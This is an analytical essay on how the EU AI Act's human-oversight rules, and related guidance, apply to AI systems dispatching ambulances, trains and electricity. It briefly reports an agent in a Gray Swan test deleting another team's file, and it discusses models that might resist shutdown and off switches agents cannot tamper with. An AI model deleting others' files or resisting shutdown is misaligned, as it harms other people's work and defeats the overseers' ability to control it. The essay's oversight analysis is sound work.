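Annex III also covers road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. In these sectors, a system is high-risk only if its supplier intends it as a *safety component*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* rewrote the definition of that term in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger any of these. Software that serves only efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

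That last exception is important because companies usually sell dispatching software as a way to save time or money. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that a system can qualify because of what could happen if it fails, even if it seems to have nothing to do with safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) are narrower, but they date from May, before the new definition. They exclude software that merely optimises cost or performance. Their examples roughly distinguish advising from acting. A platform that only analyses traffic flow is not high-risk, but a system that adjusts traffic lights or gives some road users priority is, partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock and block ambulances.

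Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026), the operator must also be one that its national government has identified as critical, and assessors should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. They should not assume that a backup will work, since the one for UK flight plans failed within seconds of the main system. The guidelines state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

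A machine-learning version of Australia's electricity dispatch engine would be hard to classify in Europe. Minimising cost sounds like optimisation, but setting reserves too low could contribute to a blackout, so the engine would probably be high-risk under the July definition. The existing engine uses linear programming and may not count as AI, although it would do the same damage if it set reserves too low.

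### Trains, aircraft and robotaxis

Annex III does not list rail or air traffic. The EU regulates AI safety components in trains, aircraft and cars through the product laws for those industries, and Article 14 does not apply directly to these components. The EU expects the product laws to adopt matching requirements eventually.

For aviation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules. This gives the Commission more freedom than if it had to apply them.

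A railway dispatching assistant could fall outside both sets of rules, because it may not be a safety component if the interlocking blocks every dangerous route. It would be one if it could authorise a train to pass a signal at stop.

### When the duties start

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension.

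According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Even without such changes, a system used by a public authority must comply by 2 August 2030. This deadline will affect many road agencies and ambulance services.

The exemption covers a whole type and model. A supplier that installs one dispatching system in November 2027 could therefore sell identical ones to private utilities in 2029 without meeting Article 14. The meaning of "identical" is less clear for a learned system. The cooling controller that DeepMind, Google and Trane tested retrained its networks every day, and regulators will have to decide how much retraining counts as a significant change in design.

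### Article 14 at a million decisions a day

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision. Its demands apply as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, and Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. It requires suppliers to design the system so that its supervisors can do the following:

| What supervisors must be able to do | For each decision | For the whole system |
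|---|---|---|
| Understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it | No | Yes, with test results, error rates and alarms |
| Stay aware of the risk of over-reliance | Only for decisions they review | Yes, with training and planted errors |
| Interpret its output correctly | Only for samples and flagged cases | Yes, with displays that show patterns |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Only if they notice in time | Yes, by cancelling groups of orders |
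| Stop it and leave it in a safe state | Not applicable | Yes, if a fallback can carry the traffic |

A large volume of decisions makes it easier to monitor the whole system. A million decisions a day is about 41,700 an hour. If 1% of them normally send a vehicle on a detour, a supervisor should see about 417 detours an hour. Chance alone would rarely move that number by more than 40 or so, so a jump to 500 is a strong sign that something has changed. Real detours vary with weather and traffic, so an alarm threshold would need a wider margin.

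The requirement on over-reliance is weak. Supervisors must be able to remain aware of their tendency to trust the machine, but awareness may not change what they do. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. To find out whether its supervisors resist bad output, an operator has to test them.

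An order to produce 160 megawatts is easy to interpret literally, but to judge whether 160 is right, a supervisor needs to see the demand forecast, line limits and reserve requirement behind it. Nobody can study these 12 times a second, but a supervisor can study them for a flagged case.

Overriding individual orders is possible for only a tiny share of them. Suppose the system issues $r$ orders a second, each order waits $w$ seconds before it takes effect, and a supervisor needs $s$ seconds to review one. There are $rw$ orders waiting at any time, and the supervisor can review $w/s$ of them before they take effect. The share is

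$$\frac{w/s}{rw} = \frac{1}{rs}$$

At a million orders a day and 30 seconds per review, the supervisor can review about 0.3% of orders. Lengthening the delay on every order from five minutes to ten would not increase this share, but it would give a filter more time to pick out the right orders to review.

Cancelling orders as a group is much more useful than cancelling them one at a time. With a five-minute wait, about 3,500 orders are pending. If a faulty map affects 1% of them, the supervisor has 35 bad orders to cancel but time for only ten, and the system issues another 35 bad orders in the meantime. A command to hold every order that relies on that map would stop them all at once. Article 14 gives supervisors the power to override "in any particular situation", and a faulty map is arguably one situation, even though it affects many orders.

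### What it means to reverse an order

Article 14 refers to reversing the system's *output*. An AI dispatcher's output is an order, so the natural reading is that a supervisor must be able to withdraw or countermand that order. The Act cannot require anyone to undo what has already happened.

If the order is still pending, withdrawing it prevents the harm. Once a vehicle has started to move, the supervisor has to issue a second order, and the time spent following the first is lost. An ambulance that has driven four minutes the wrong way needs another four to return to where it started, so the patient loses eight minutes. Dispatch errors are even harder to undo in electricity, as Australia's software fault of 2022 showed, because nobody can change how much power a generator has already produced.

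Reversing many orders at once can also be dangerous. Suppose an AI system wrongly tells 20 power stations to increase output by 50 megawatts each. If a supervisor reverses all the orders an hour later, the grid loses 1,000 megawatts that other plants have already adjusted to. On a railway, a train may be unable to go back because the track behind it is no longer free. A reversal is therefore a new dispatching decision and has to go through the protection layer like any other.

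The stop button has a similar problem. Article 14 requires a procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The software is easy to stop, but aircraft will still be in flight, and the manual fallback may handle far less traffic, as it did for UK flight plans in 2023. An operator with a working stop button could therefore be unable to use it when traffic is heavy. The Act mentions backup plans in Article 15, but as one way to make a system robust and not as a general duty.

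Technical standards come closer to what a control room needs. Sharma and Pursiainen describe ISO/IEC TS 8200, from the International Organization for Standardization. It deals with observing an AI system, transferring control of it and verifying that the transfer works. Another standard, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers using conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, as an interlocking does for equipment that a train dispatcher controls.

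### Guidance for industrial control systems

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies in other countries published voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and equipment that control physical processes, such as those in power stations and waterworks.

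The agencies' guidance is blunter about language models than the AI Act is. The agencies advise that such models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. They hold people responsible for functional safety, meaning the parts of a system that keep it from causing harm. They also want operators to plan for the AI's failure, so that staff can bypass it and return to conventional or manual control. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills this requires.

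The advice on language models is fairly clear for a grid control room. An agent could draft a maintenance schedule, but it should not decide whether a power line is safe to switch back on. The advice is harder to apply in ambulance dispatch, where choosing which patient waits is itself a safety decision. An ambulance control room that followed the same principle would not let a language model assign ambulances without a person's approval.

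The advice on manual operation would be stronger if it specified that utilities should state how much of their normal workload staff can handle by hand, for how long, and when they last practised. Otherwise, a utility can truthfully report that it has a manual fallback even if the fallback can handle only a small part of that workload.

Guidance on AI agents followed in 2026. In May, the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to require human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. It also recommends running an agent's off switch on separate infrastructure, where the agent cannot tamper with it.

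The checkpoint for irreversible actions works well for an agent that deletes files or sends payments, because most of its other actions can be undone. In dispatching, nearly every order is partly irreversible, since it uses up time or fuel. If a control room applied the checkpoint literally, people would have to approve almost every order. A threshold based on likely harm would be more practical. For example, a person might have to approve any order that leaves a district without a free ambulance.

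### Autonomy that a system has to earn

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It is mainly a list of research priorities, but a companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. Under the principle on human oversight, people should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk, sensitivity and reversibility of the action, because they cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. They can also review actions in batches or use other AI systems to help. As an agent proves reliable, its operator can relax the approval requirements.

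This suits dispatching better than a rule that a person must always have the final say. The difficulty is how much proof is enough. Suppose staff check 10,000 of a dispatcher's decisions and find no errors. If errors are independent, the highest error rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}$$

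At a million decisions a day, that would still allow about 300 errors a day. The checks also reveal little about common-cause failures, which may not occur during the trial. An operator could use this evidence to relax approvals for decisions where errors would be scattered and do little harm, but it should keep the limits that protect against one fault spreading everywhere.

Another of the ten principles is that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent, using controls that operate outside the agent's own reasoning. The companion report favours several degrees of intervention over a single off switch. A dispatching system could first slow down, then lose permission to act in one district, then hand over to fixed rules, and finally stop. This would often be safer than an abrupt halt, because the fallback would not have to handle all the traffic at once.

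Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, sets out how the company's models should behave. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models would have to accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

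A model trained to accept shutdown is better than one that resists it. However, an operator cannot test a model's willingness to obey the way it can test a switch, so the external controls in the Singapore principles are still necessary in case the training fails. The training may also prevent harm in some cases where nobody reaches the switch in time.

Failing a task rather than breaking a rule is a good default for an agent that writes software. It would have stopped the agent in Gray Swan's test from deleting another team's file. In dispatching, though, a failed task can mean that no ambulance goes out, so the agent has to report the failure immediately to someone who has time to act on it.

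Sometimes no dispatch decision satisfies every rule. Australia's dispatch engine resolves such cases with penalties set in advance. A language-model dispatcher would also need advance instructions on which rules it may break, in what order, and which it must never break.

### Blame without control

A serious objection to all these duties is that they may mainly give everyone else somebody to blame if the person with the formal power to override a system has no real chance of using it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a 2019 paper quoted in The Straits Times, Elish describes a person who "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system malfunctions.

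A supervisor of a million decisions a day fits this description well. An investigator who starts from one fatal order can easily show that the supervisor had a button to cancel it, but may overlook the 3,500 other orders on the screen. Similarly, before the 1992 launch in London, managers blamed ambulance crews for wrong data that came partly from radio black spots.

The AI Act places its duties on organisations. The supplier must design the system for effective oversight, and the operator must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. An operator that assigns one untrained person to supervise the system has itself broken the law. However, these duties do not stop an employer from dismissing a supervisor, or a prosecutor from charging one under ordinary criminal law.

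Another reply is that airline pilots have supervised automation for decades. According to the column in The Straits Times, they can do this because they are trained in how the automation can fail and occasionally fly by hand. Pilots show that a person can supervise a machine and reasonably be held responsible for the result. But a pilot watches one aircraft and has direct controls, so the comparison fits a train dispatcher with 20 minutes to act much better than it fits someone watching thousands of orders.

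Abolishing the supervisor's role would not solve the problem either, because somebody needs the authority to stop a system that is going wrong. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend having a human in command during crises. Under that arrangement, responsibility for a bad order could lie with whoever set the limits that allowed it, often a manager or an engineer who was not on shift.

Investigators could use the system's logs to check whether a supervisor had time to stop a wrong order. Suppose the order took effect after 20 seconds, the alarm sounded after 15, and a trained supervisor needs 30 seconds to respond. No supervisor could have stopped it, so the fault lies with the people who chose the 20-second delay and the alarm. If the alarm sounded ten minutes before the order took effect and the supervisor ignored it, the supervisor bears more of the blame, unless the same alarm had been false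 400 times that month. An operator could do this calculation before putting the system into use, tell supervisors which orders they can realistically stop, and accept responsibility for the rest.
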